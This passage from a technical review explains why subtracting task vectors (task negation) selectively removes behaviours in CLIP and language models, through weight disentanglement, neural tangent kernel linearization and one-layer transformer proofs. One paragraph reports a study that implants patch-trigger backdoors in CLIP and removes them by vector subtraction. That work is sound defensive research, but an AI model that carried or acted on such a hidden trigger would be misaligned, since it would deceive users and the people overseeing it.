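Weight disentanglement may only restate the finding it is supposed to explain. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues first define successful task arithmetic as each vector changing the output only on its own task's inputs. They then rewrite this as the sum of separate terms above and call the equivalence "trivial". *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) treats the property as the "ideal objective" of task arithmetic, which makes it a goal rather than a cause. Liu and colleagues call it "a phenomenological description of the desired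 outcome". If they are right, saying that subtraction spared ImageNet because the weights are disentangled describes the result without explaining it.

The concept adds to the accuracy figures because it applies to individual outputs over a range of coefficients, and researchers can measure where it fails. By measuring this, they found a difference between pre-trained and random networks and a trend with model size. Still, a causal explanation needs a condition that researchers can check without first making the edit and measuring the damage.

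Liu and colleagues propose such a condition, which they call task-feature specialization. A model has it if different tasks rely on separate internal features, so that recognizing cars and recognizing digits share none. Fine-tuning on digits would then change only features that don't affect the model's answers about cars. They prove that specialization is sufficient for weight disentanglement, assuming that outputs change in proportion to the weights.

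Their theory also implies that, in a specialized model, the columns of each weight matrix that serve different tasks should be at right angles to each other. They found that the angles between columns in CLIP ViT-B/16 cluster sharply around 90 degrees.

This is weak evidence for specialization, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. A network with random weights would show much the same pattern, and such networks fail at task arithmetic. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by drawing the inference only for models trained effectively on diverse data. They also acknowledge that full specialization "rarely holds in practice", since real tasks share features. Their proof doesn't apply in those cases, so they change the fine-tuning to produce more orthogonal updates.

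*Task Vector Bases* (2025) gives a condition on the task vectors themselves. Suppose the cosine between any two task vectors is at most ε in size, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same or opposite directions. According to its theorem, subtracting one vector raises the loss on another task by at most

L × C × (3/2 + ε)

where L is a constant for the other task and C is small because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. The angle makes surprisingly little difference to this limit. Going from right angles (ε = 0) to identical directions (ε = 1) raises it only from 1.5LC to 2.5LC. Most of the protection comes from the small size of the change, which should protect the target task as well. The theorem therefore gives a reason for limited damage but not for the large gap between the target and the control.

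Shi and Wang argue that ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee disentanglement, because training on the data to forget does nothing to stop the vector from affecting other inputs. They conclude that subtraction "suffers from weight entanglement". Their argument establishes only that interference is possible, and the CLIP measurements show that it is often small. But it does make it harder to explain why pre-trained models come close to disentanglement, since nothing in the fine-tuning enforces it.

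### Behaviors that share their inputs

The definition also assumes that tasks have separate inputs, as digits and traffic signs do. But toxicity is a way of answering, and almost any prompt can receive a toxic or a civil reply. If D includes all those prompts, hardly any inputs remain outside it for the condition to protect. Yet subtraction made GPT-2 Large much less toxic with little change in perplexity.

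One reply is that a language model's input is all the text so far, including the part of the answer it has already written. A half-finished insult is a different input from a half-finished polite answer, even if both follow the same prompt. Subtracting the task vector could therefore change the next token mainly in hostile contexts. This fits the small change in perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which rarely resemble hostile comments. The reply is less convincing for the token at which an answer first turns toxic, because the same preceding text could also lead to a civil answer.

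Inputs can be separate even when they look almost identical. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model, such as giving every picture with a certain small patch a label the attacker chose. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models on 2,000 pictures containing the trigger and subtracted the resulting vector. In a model trained on CIFAR-100, the patch attack's success rate fell from 99.96% to 0.02%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 88.8% to 85.6%. Across three datasets and three kinds of trigger, the average success rate fell below 2%, and the models kept about 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy. Heatmaps for the patch attack showed little interference between the clean and triggered tasks at small coefficients.

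The trigger marks exactly which inputs belong to the unwanted behavior, but toxicity has no such marker. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) provides some evidence that behaviors like toxicity need a different removal method. A training objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while one aimed at the patterns of internal activity that accompany toxic text reduced it by 6% to 24%. Both methods retrain the model instead of subtracting a vector, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about task negation.

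Language tasks generally overlap more than image tasks. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) suggests this is one reason combining fine-tuned models preserves less of their performance on language than on images. But language and image models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of overlap.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, use a definition that does not require separate inputs. They combine two task vectors, a and b, in a language model and compare the result with a simple prediction:

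scores with both = scores with a + scores with b − original scores

The scores are the numbers the model assigns to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Interference is the difference between the vectors' combined effect on the scores and the sum of their separate effects, relative to the total change in the output. Both vectors may change the answer to the same prompt without interfering, as long as their combined effect equals that sum.

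In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a code vector interfered more with a safety vector than with a math vector. The difference was 6.0 percentage points on code prompts, 7.6 on general instructions and 0.1 on math prompts. Safety training, like toxicity, concerns how a model responds, and the code vector interfered with the safety vector on ordinary coding requests.

The difference also depended on the prompt format. On a public set of code prompts, it was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts in the fine-tuning template, but it was 12.5 in a chat template not used in training the vectors. They attribute the fall to a larger total change in the output, which they divide by, rather than to weaker interaction between the vectors. Either way, a test that uses only the training format could miss the interference.

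Zhu and colleagues tested only coefficients from 0 to 1.2, so their measurements do not cover subtraction. Their definition also could not detect collateral damage from a single subtraction, because with only one vector the prediction is always exact, however much the edit harms the model.

A suitable condition for toxicity would have to compare possible answers to the same prompt. The edited model should give toxic answers less often but keep the relative probabilities of the civil ones. The GPT-2 experiment did not measure this, so the edited model could have become evasive on every controversial subject without this showing up in its toxicity score or its perplexity on Wikipedia.

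## Theory: the kernel account of reversing an update

Weight disentanglement does not explain why the target task should fail, and researchers can check whether a network has this property only by making the edit. The kernel account tries to address both problems by assuming that a network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights. Under that assumption, subtracting the task vector reverses fine-tuning's effect on each output, so it has little effect on outputs that fine-tuning barely changed.

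Earlier researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuned models behave in roughly this way. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP and found that it describes subtraction better than addition, but can't fully explain either.

### Replacing the network with a straight line

Take a single output of the network, such as the score it gives to the correct class. The gradient of that output, written ∇f(x; θ0), is a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the output rises as that weight increases from its pre-trained value. For a small change in the weights, the output changes by approximately the inner product of that change with the gradient, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

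f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + (θ − θ0) · ∇f(x; θ0)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. A linearized model uses the right-hand side as its output. That output is linear in the weights, but it can still depend on the picture in complicated ways because the gradient differs from picture to picture.

In a linearized model, fine-tuning and subtraction give

fine-tuned: f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0)
edited: f(x; θ0) − λ τ · ∇f(x; θ0)

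The same number, τ · ∇f(x; θ0), appears in both lines. If fine-tuning raised the correct class's score by 2, subtraction with λ = 0.5 lowers it by 1 from its value at θ0. This is why the target task fails. The trend from fine-tuning continues beyond θ0 because a straight line has the same slope on both sides.

The formula also fits the benchmark results, where tasks that gained little from fine-tuning tended to lose little from subtraction. In a linearized model, subtraction changes the outputs by −λ times the change from fine-tuning.

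### A worked example

Suppose a network has two weights, the task vector is τ = (2, 0), and we test the network on one picture from the target task and one from the control task. Each picture's score is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, so the network classifies the picture correctly when the score is positive.

The target picture has a score of 0.8 and a gradient of (1, 0). The gradient's inner product with τ is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, so subtraction lowers the picture's score by 2λ. The control picture has a score of 1.5 and a gradient of (0.1, 1). Here the inner product is 0.2, so the score falls by only 0.2λ.

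| λ | Target score | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| 7.5 | −14.2 | 0 |

The target's answer flips at λ = 0.4 and the control's only at λ = 7.5. At λ = 1, the control picture has lost 13% of its lead, but the model still gives the right answer, so the loss doesn't show up in accuracy. A second control picture with the same gradient and a lead of only 0.05 would flip at λ = 0.25, before the target does. A drop of two or three points in ImageNet accuracy could therefore come from a slight shift in the scores of most pictures that changes the answer only where the model was already unsure.

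The target's score keeps falling after it passes zero, so the model ranks the correct class further and further below a rival. This would explain how CLIP's accuracy on handwritten digits could fall so far below chance, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost its knowledge of the digits.

The example also shows why large steps are less selective when the score is accuracy. In a linearized model, the target's shift is ten times the control's at every λ. But as λ grows, target pictures that have already flipped can't flip again, while more control pictures reach zero. Park and Cho found that going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1 removed little more of the target and did much more damage to ImageNet accuracy, a pattern that could appear even in a perfectly linear model.

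If the control's shift were exactly zero, there would be no best value of λ, because a larger step would always remove more of the behavior without damaging the control. *Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki et al., 2025) gives this as the reason that negation needs a search for λ, while a coefficient of 1 is ideal for adding vectors that don't interfere. If the control shifts even slightly, the right λ depends on how much damage the user will accept.

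### Why a random vector does little

A vector only has a large first-order effect on an output if it points along that output's gradient, and a random vector almost never does. Take a random vector of length 2 in a network with 10,000 weights. Its length is spread over 10,000 perpendicular directions, so its component along any one of them is typically

2 / √10,000 = 0.02

An output whose gradient has length 1 therefore moves by about 0.02, up or down. A task vector of the same length that points along the gradient moves the output by 2, a hundred times as much. With a hundred million weights, the ratio would be 10,000.

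Real task vectors don't align perfectly with the gradient of every target picture, so the contrast in practice is smaller. In ViT-L/14, the task vector lowered target accuracy nearly twelve times as much as a random vector of the same size. The linear account can explain some of the random vector's effect, since gradients in a real network need not have length 1. But part of that effect may come from the terms the expansion leaves out.

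### How fine-tuning builds the vector from its examples

The task vector aligns with the target's gradients because fine-tuning makes it out of them. In each step of gradient descent, the basic training method, every training example pushes the weights along its own gradient, by an amount that depends on how wrong the current output is. In a linearized model these gradients stay the same throughout training. The pushes from the whole run therefore add up to

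τ = Σ β_ν ∇f(x_ν; θ0)

where x_ν is training example number ν and β_ν is its total push. The effect of this vector on any other input x is

τ · ∇f(x; θ0) = Σ β_ν k(x_ν, x)
with k(x_ν, x) = ∇f(x_ν; θ0) · ∇f(x; θ0)

The function k is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the gradients of their outputs with respect to the weights, so it is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. The kernel comes from research on very wide networks, where the first-order expansion becomes exact throughout training as the width goes to infinity.

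Subtracting the task vector now gives

f(x; θ0 − λτ) = f(x; θ0) − λ Σ β_ν k(x_ν, x)

For an input from the target task, many similarities are large, and the sum reverses what fine-tuning did. For a control input with little similarity to any training example, the sum is close to zero. In the two-weight example, a single training picture with gradient (1, 0) and a push of 2 produces τ = (2, 0). Its kernel similarity to the control picture is 0.1, so the shift is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

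Low similarity to the training examples is enough to protect a control, but a control that resembles many of them can also be protected if their contributions cancel. Some examples have positive coefficients and others negative, so the output for a picture equally similar to both groups barely changes.

The coefficients have an exact formula if training minimizes squared error with a small penalty σ on large changes. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, derive it by treating fine-tuning as regression with the NTK. Written for the change from the pre-trained model, it is

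β = (K + σI)⁻¹ r

Here K contains the kernel similarity of every pair of training examples, I is the identity matrix, and r lists the gaps between the desired outputs and the pre-trained model's outputs. If the two already match, both r and the task vector are zero.

The CLIP experiments depart from this ideal because they used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so their task vectors aren't exact weighted sums of gradients. They also trained on classification, where each class has its own score and gradient. The formulas therefore describe how the edit tends to act better than they describe its exact size.

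The same reasoning explains why scaled-down gradient ascent can work about as well as subtraction. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that a task vector from short fine-tuning is approximately the negative gradient of the training loss. Subtracting the vector therefore moves the weights up the gradient, as gradient ascent does, and for short steps the two edits are nearly the same.

Kernel similarity could also separate behaviors that share their inputs, such as toxic and civil replies to the same prompt. The account requires the behaviors to have different gradients, which is possible even with the same input because a language model scores each possible next token and each score has its own gradient. Two insults may therefore be similar under the kernel while an insult and a polite answer to the same prompt are not.

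### Linearity alone doesn't protect the control

For a linearized model, the exact condition for leaving a control untouched is

τ · ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 for every control input x

In words, the task vector must be at right angles to the gradient of every control output. Yoshida and colleagues derive this condition and stress that making a model linear doesn't guarantee it. The two-weight network, for example, is exactly linear, but its control output still shifts by 0.2λ. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) state that if fine-tuning follows the first-order approximation, the resulting vectors are disentangled, but this holds only with a further assumption about the kernel.

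Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also ran their random-weights test on linearized models. ViT-B/32 averaged 27.8% accuracy when it learned the tasks separately, but only 3.8% after they added all eight task vectors. Task arithmetic failed even though the model was perfectly linear, so the property that pre-trained networks have and random ones lack must lie in the kernel itself.

Measuring the disentanglement error requires editing the model, but testing the right-angle condition requires only the task vector and gradients at θ0. Yoshida and colleagues measure how far a pair of tasks departs from the condition by averaging the squared size of τ · ∇f(x; θ0), using each task's vector on the other task's images. In linearized ViT-B/32 models, the average was 4.1 for cars and handwritten digits, 6.6 for textures and traffic signs, and 10.1 for satellite images and aerial scenes. The last pair has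 the most similar images, so its overlap would be expected to be the largest if overlap comes from kernel similarity.

For each of the 28 pairs of the eight tasks, they then added the two task vectors and compared the overlap with the share of accuracy that the combined model kept. The correlation was −0.80 for ViT-B/32, −0.84 for ViT-B/16 and −0.61 for ViT-L/14. Because these models were linearized, the overlap is by definition the size of the interference in the outputs, so some correlation was almost certain. Predicting the damage that subtraction causes in ordinary networks would be a harder test.

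### Patterns that stay within one task

The right-angle condition applies to one vector at a time. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also looked for a property of the kernel that would protect all the tasks from each other. They used the fact that a kernel can be written as a sum of patterns over the inputs:

k(x, x′) = Σ μ_ρ φ_ρ(x) φ_ρ(x′)

Any change that fine-tuning can make to a linearized model's output is a weighted sum of patterns, Σ c_ρ φ_ρ(x). Each pattern φ_ρ is an eigenfunction of the kernel and assigns a number to every input. Its eigenvalue μ_ρ sets how much it contributes to the kernel.

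In a toy example with two aerial photographs and two pictures of cars, each picture has a kernel similarity of 1 with itself, the aerial photographs have a similarity of 0.5 with each other, the cars have a similarity of 0.3 with each other, and the aerial photographs have no similarity to the cars. This kernel has four eigenfunctions. Two are zero on the cars, and of these, one has equal values on the two aerial photographs and the other has opposite values. The remaining two follow the same pattern on the cars and are zero on the aerial photographs.

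If instead every pair of pictures had a similarity of 0.5, the strongest pattern would raise the outputs on all four together. Fine-tuning on aerial photographs would rely on that pattern and so shift the outputs on the car pictures as well.

An eigenfunction is localized if it is zero outside one task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that task arithmetic works in a linearized model if each task uses only eigenfunctions localized on its own inputs. For a picture of a car, every term that the aerial task contributes has a factor φ_ρ(x) that equals zero, so the aerial task's vector does not change the model's output for that picture. This holds for every coefficient, including the negative ones used in subtraction.

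To see whether CLIP has such patterns, they computed the NTK of ViT-B/32 for 200 random pictures from RESISC45, the aerial-scene dataset, and 200 from the car dataset. They extracted the patterns available to a model fine-tuned on RESISC45 and added up their squared values at each picture:

local energy at x = Σ φ_ρ(x)²

This local energy was much higher on the aerial scenes than on the cars. The curves for different output classes almost coincided, and other pairs of datasets gave similar results. In a randomly initialized network the patterns were much less localized, which fits its failure at task arithmetic.

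The measurement supports the account, but the test is fairly easy because aerial scenes look nothing like cars, whereas ImageNet overlaps with some of the target tasks. Some of the concentration may come from the method. The kernel compares the aerial pictures with themselves as well as with the cars, and a picture usually has a high similarity to itself in any network. That may be why even random networks showed some localization.

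A second measurement suggests that localization in CLIP is only partial. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* directly reports the squared size of τ · ∇f(x; θ0) for images from the vector's own task and from other tasks. After plain linearized fine-tuning, the values for the two groups were not clearly separated. They separated well only when training also penalized the vector's effect on other tasks.

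Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that localization is also not always necessary. Suppose two patterns both equal 0.3 on every car picture but differ on aerial scenes. Neither pattern is localized, but a task that uses the first with a coefficient of 1 and the second with −1 changes the aerial scores without changing the car scores, because the patterns cancel on the car pictures.

Such cancellation is impossible if the eigenfunctions that aren't zero on a task's inputs are linearly independent there, meaning that no combination of them adds up to zero. Localization is then also necessary. The researchers give the example of inputs spread evenly around a ring. For fully connected and convolutional networks with random weights, the eigenfunctions are then waves that run around the whole ring. Waves of different frequencies can't cancel throughout a segment of the ring, so these networks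 can't perform task arithmetic on such inputs.

### Negation in linearized models

If first-order effects produce the forgetting, negation should still work in a model that has only first-order effects. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned CLIP normally and subtracted the resulting task vector inside the linearized model. In the second, they also fine-tuned inside the linearized model, so that the vector suited it. Both versions start from the same outputs as ordinary CLIP, because the linearization is exact at θ0.

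The table gives average accuracy on the eight target tasks in percent, with ImageNet accuracy in parentheses. The researchers chose λ separately for each method under the usual 95% rule.

| Model | Before | Ordinary negation | Linearized model, ordinary vectors | Linearized model, vectors trained in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 (63.4) | 24.0 (60.7) | 14.8 (60.3) | 10.9 (60.8) |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 (68.3) | 19.2 (64.6) | 10.8 (64.8) | 11.3 (64.8) |
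| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 (75.5) | 18.0 (72.5) | 12.1 (71.8) | 7.9 (72.5) |

The two middle columns of results, ordinary negation and ordinary vectors in the linearized model, give the more informative comparison for the theory. Both use the same vectors and starting outputs, but the linearized model has none of the nonlinear effects. Removing those effects lowered target accuracy by a further 9.2 points in ViT-B/32, 8.4 in ViT-B/16 and 5.9 in ViT-L/14, at similar ImageNet accuracy. The first-order part of the edit is therefore enough to produce selective forgetting, and the nonlinear part seems to interfere with it.

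Training the vectors in the linearized model helped further in the smallest and largest models, but not in ViT-B/16. The total improvement over ordinary negation was 13.1 points in the smallest model, 7.9 in ViT-B/16 and 10.1 in the largest.

Other groups have repeated the comparison between ordinary negation and the fully linearized version. Yoshida and colleagues found that linearization lowered target accuracy from 24.0% to 11.8% in ViT-B/32, from 20.3% to 8.8% in ViT-B/16 and from 18.4% to 8.3% in ViT-L/14. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* reports drops from 20.4% to 9.3%, 20.4% to 8.3% and 18.1% to 7.5% for the same three models, in the same order.

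The linearized version's advantage doesn't depend on the search for λ. Yoshida and colleagues also subtracted the full vector, with λ = 1, which breaks the 95% rule. In ViT-B/32, the linearized version removed more of the target behavior and did less damage, leaving 6.3% accuracy on the targets and 57.2% on ImageNet, compared with 10.9% and 44.7% for ordinary negation. In ViT-L/14, target accuracy fell to 3.0% with the linearized version and 15.2% with ordinary negation, with ImageNet accuracy at about 68% for both.

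There is much less evidence for language models. Yoshida and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment on the small version of GPT-2, where toxic outputs fell from 1.3% to 1.1% with ordinary negation and to 0.9% with linearized fine-tuning. Perplexity rose from 29.4 to 29.7 and 29.6, respectively. Toxic outputs were so rare to begin with that a difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

Linearized models also take two to three times as long to run as ordinary ones and need about twice the memory in training. The low accuracies in the table were measured on the linearized models, so a developer who wants them has to use the linear approximation in place of the original network. Subtracting the same vectors from ordinary CLIP might not give the same result.

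### What the straight line leaves out

The kernel account would fully explain ordinary task negation if ordinary fine-tuning stayed close to the linear approximation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by adding each ordinary task vector to the linearized model. If the approximation held, this model would perform about as well on the task as the fine-tuned one. The linearized model performed significantly worse for all three sizes of CLIP model, so part of what the models learned during fine-tuning depends on nonlinear effects.

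They also added all eight task vectors at once to test whether task arithmetic used only the linear part. This raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in ordinary ViT-B/32. The same vectors raised it only to 57.1% in the linearized model, which is 38% of the ordinary model's gain. The linear part accounted for 48% of the gain in ViT-B/16 and 52% in ViT-L/14. Favero concludes from these experiments that task arithmetic is "not merely a consequence of model linearity".

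It may seem odd that dropping the nonlinear part hurts addition and helps subtraction. The next term of the expansion suggests a reason. Write s for τ · ∇f(x; θ0), and c for the rate at which the slope itself changes along τ. Then

after fine-tuning: f(x; θ0) + s + ½c
after subtraction: f(x; θ0) − λs + ½λ²c

Reversing the step changes the sign of s but not of the term with c, because the square of a negative number is positive. If curvature helped raise the correct class's score during fine-tuning, it also adds to that score during subtraction. In the worked example, a curvature of c = 1 would raise the fine-tuned target score from 2.8 to 3.3 and delay the flip from λ = 0.4 to about 0.45. A control with s = 0, which is safe under the linear account, would still shift by ½λ²c. Curvature could therefore make the target behavior harder to remove and also harm the control, but nobody has measured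 these terms for the CLIP vectors.

Larger models seem closer to linear. In the tests on CLIP, the gap between the ordinary and linearized versions narrowed with size, both for single-task accuracy and for negation with ordinary vectors. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight has to change less when a model has more of them, so the model stays in the region where the linear approximation is good. This would help explain why subtraction worked best on the largest CLIP model.

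Jin and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's attention modules, which control how the network combines information from different areas of a picture. The resulting models matched their linear approximations more closely than fully fine-tuned ones did. Training only some of the weights can therefore bring an ordinary network closer to the conditions of the kernel account without the drawbacks of linearizing it.

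For language models, how well the approximation holds depends on the task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight model, by training small added matrices, with a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights. They prove that a strong enough penalty limits the distance between the model and its linearized version, although the limit loosens as training continues. On a grammar-judgment task, a moderate penalty reduced the divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy at about 80%.

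The relation was less regular when the models classified the sentiment of sentences. The distance between the two models' outputs was 2.8 without a penalty, rose to 3.4 with a weak one, and fell to 1.7 only with a penalty strong enough to lower accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. The researchers did not test subtraction, but a developer can't assume that a language model's task vector came from nearly linear fine-tuning.

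## Proofs for a one-layer transformer, and what they assume

The kernel account assumes that a network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights, which is only partly true of CLIP. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* and prove that task negation can work in a nonlinear transformer, the type of network used in CLIP and most language models. To make the proof possible, they reduce the network to one layer and use very simple data.

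### Tasks with one deciding pattern

The network takes a sequence of tokens, each a list of d numbers, and outputs +1 or −1. In each task, one pattern μ determines the label. A token can carry μ, its opposite −μ, or one of many patterns that don't affect the label. The label is +1 if more tokens carry μ than −μ, and −1 if more carry −μ. For example, an input with four μ tokens, one −μ token and five irrelevant tokens has the label +1.

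The relation between two tasks depends on the inner product of their patterns:

α = μ1 · μ2

This is the task correlation. (In this section, α means this correlation, not a scaling coefficient.) It ranges from −1 to 1 because each pattern has length 1. When α is positive, the tasks are aligned, so evidence for +1 in one is also evidence for +1 in the other. When α is negative, the tasks are contradictory, so the same evidence points to opposite answers. When α is zero, they are unrelated.

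Li and colleagues fine-tune the network separately on a control task, which gives τ1, and on a target task, which gives τ2. The edited model is

θ_new = θ0 + τ1 − λτ2

The edited model should succeed at the control task and fail at the target task. In ordinary task negation, the model's control abilities come from pre-training, but here the control ability comes from adding τ1.

### What the theorem guarantees

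The theorem measures failure by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), where f is the network's output and y is the correct label. This loss is zero only if the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. The edit succeeds if

control loss ≤ Θ(ε) + λβ
target loss ≥ Θ(1)

The symbol Θ omits constant factors, and ε is the error that fine-tuning leaves on each task. The small number β limits the damage from each unit of λ. Li and colleagues give it as about 1/d in slides on the paper. If each token has d = 1,000 numbers, subtracting the full target vector would add an unknown constant times about 0.001 to the upper limit on the control loss.

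Which values of λ work depends on the task correlation:

| Tasks | Task correlation | Values of λ covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | α = 0 | 0 and above, with a limit on control loss that rises with λ |
| Contradictory | α < 0 | from about 0 up to a constant times 1/α² |
| Aligned | α > 0, but not close to 1 | no positive value, only 0 or adding a little of τ2 |

For aligned tasks, the theorem gives no guarantee for any nonzero subtraction. The proof shows that the control loss grows at least in proportion to λα until the control task fails too, so removing a task does more damage to tasks that have more in common with it.

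### How the proof works

In the toy network, fine-tuning makes tokens that carry the task's pattern attend mainly to each other, so the network gives them more weight than irrelevant tokens. It also makes some neurons strongly sensitive to μ or −μ, while the others change little. Each task vector therefore amplifies its own pattern and has almost no effect on patterns orthogonal to it.

If an output counts as positive when it favors the correct answer, the main terms in the proof are roughly

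control output: 1 − λα
target output: α − λ

For unrelated tasks, the control output stays at 1 for every λ, while the target output is below zero for any positive λ. With a task correlation of −0.5 and λ = 1, the control output rises to 1.5 and the target output falls to −1.5, so the subtraction helps the control task. With a task correlation of 0.5, the same subtraction lowers the control output to 0.5.

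The upper limit on λ for contradictory tasks comes from a change in attention that these expressions leave out. Attention compares one token with another, so the overlap α between the patterns enters twice, and subtraction multiplies the strength of attention to the control pattern by 1 − λα². Because α is squared, this factor shrinks for contradictory tasks as well as aligned ones. It reaches zero at λ = 1/α², and around that point the network can no longer pick out the tokens it needs for the control task.

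The expressions also show that the theorem's standard for forgetting is weak. With a task correlation of 0.5 and λ = 0, the target output is 0.5. The network still gives the correct answer, but its hinge loss of 0.5 is large enough to count as forgetting. Aligned tasks can therefore meet the theorem's standard without any subtraction.

Because fine-tuning mostly strengthens one direction, Li and colleagues can replace the weight changes with rank-one matrices, the simplest nonzero kind, and prove that this has little effect on the guarantees. They can also discard the changes to the less affected neurons. In this model, most of the weight changes in a task vector could therefore contribute little to the forgetting.

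### Odd and even digits in two colors

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on a real network by fine-tuning a small vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, to tell odd digits from even ones. The digits were red or green, and the researchers varied how well color predicted whether a digit was odd or even. In the control task, 95% of odd digits and 5% of even digits were red. The target task used one of three color schemes, which made it unrelated to the control task, aligned with it or contradictory to it.

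A real dataset has no single pattern μ, so they estimated the task correlation from how similar the two fine-tuned models' outputs were on the same pictures. They then tried coefficients in steps of 0.2 and chose the one with the largest gap between control and target accuracy. The table gives results in percent, along with the target accuracy of a hypothetical model that calls every red digit odd and every green digit even.

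| Target task | Odd digits that are red | Estimated task correlation | Best λ | Control accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy from color alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50 | 0.164 | 0.6 | 95.02 | 50.34 | 50 |
| Aligned | 90 | 0.891 | 0 | 95.20 | 90.51 | 90 |
| Contradictory | 5 | −0.849 | 1.0 | 94.21 | 4.97 | 5 |

For unrelated tasks, the edited model fell to chance on the target and kept its accuracy on the control. For aligned tasks, no coefficient worked better than subtracting nothing, which left accuracy on the target at 90.51%.

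The 4.97% in the contradictory case comes from the color cue rather than from especially thorough forgetting. The control task teaches the model that red usually means odd, but in the target task 95% of odd digits are green, so a model that follows the control's rule gets nearly every target picture wrong. As with CLIP's below-chance score on handwritten digits, the model still has information needed for the target task.

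All three target scores are within a point of what color alone would give, and so are the control scores. The edited models behave as if they had learned only the control task's color rule, which would also happen if the target vector had been left out. Li and colleagues report that forgetting succeeds from λ = 0 upward for both unrelated and contradictory tasks. The experiment supports the prediction that subtraction spares an unrelated control, but it provides little evidence about whether subtraction removes an ability the model had.

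The same experiment confirms that task correlation has the opposite effect on addition. The best attempt to combine the two contradictory tasks in one model reached 79.54% on one and 62.52% on the other.

### Forgetting one of three novels

The language-model experiment does start with a model that has learned the material to be removed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They separately fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone, and subtracted the resulting vector from the model trained on all three. The vector therefore came from fine-tuning a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on the books, the arrangement that worked better for Rezaei and colleagues on the fictional authors.

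The researchers scored the model's continuations with a version of ROUGE that runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage fall in this score at λ = 1. The last two columns show results with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

| Book | Estimated correlation with the target | Phi-1.5, full vector | Phi-1.5, LoRA vector | Phi-3-small, LoRA vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
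| *Harry Potter 1* (target) | – | 37.23 | 35.53 | 55.61 |
| *Harry Potter 2* | 0.498 | 34.71 | 24.11 | 41.85 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.239 | 15.13 | 13.83 | 20.65 |

The paper's scores of 0.2688 before subtraction and 0.1563 after it give a fall of 41.85%, although the paper states 52.29%. The correlations are for Phi-1.5; Phi-3-small is larger, with 7 billion weights.

The model lost more of the more closely related book, as the theorem would suggest. With the full vector, it lost almost as much of the sequel as of the target. The LoRA vector separated the two books somewhat better and removed nearly as much of the target as the full vector did. LoRA trained only 0.35% of the weights, which fits the proof's claim that a simple vector is enough.

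The scores are a rough measure of forgetting. Phi-1.5 scored only about 0.22 on the target book before the edit, so it was far from reciting the book. The score of 0.1389 after the edit could reflect lost knowledge of the book or just worse prose. All three texts are novels, and a control such as news or computer code would have helped to separate these explanations. The scores also seem somewhat noisy, since the target's score at λ = 0, where the vector has no effect, was about 0.22 in one Phi-1.5 experiment and 0.24 in the other.

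### Removing an ability the model never had

For unrelated tasks, the theorem already holds at λ = 0, where the model is θ0 + τ1. That model has learned the control task but fails at the target task because it was never trained on it. Subtracting τ2 pushes the output further toward the wrong answer, but it doesn't remove an ability to do the target task, because θ0 + τ1 didn't have that ability.

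Li and colleagues call θ0 the pre-trained model, but their analysis draws its trainable weights at random from a narrow range around zero. The proof relies on these near-zero weights to treat the task vector as nearly equal to the fine-tuned model's entire weights. Favero reports that task arithmetic fails in real vision transformers when fine-tuning starts from random weights. It succeeds in the toy network because the data already separate the tasks, with patterns orthogonal to each other and to everything irrelevant. Real tasks can share parts, as overlapping robot skills do, and the theorem doesn't explain how pre-training would separate them.

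The result can be stretched to cover a learned ability. Suppose earlier training had taught the toy network both tasks and left it with the weights θ0 + τ1 + τ2. Subtracting λτ2 gives

θ0 + τ1 + (1 − λ)τ2

For unrelated tasks, subtraction meets the theorem's conditions once λ reaches 1. The control output stays near 1, and the target output falls from 1 to about 0. The target behavior is actually removed, and the result resembles the experiment with the novels.

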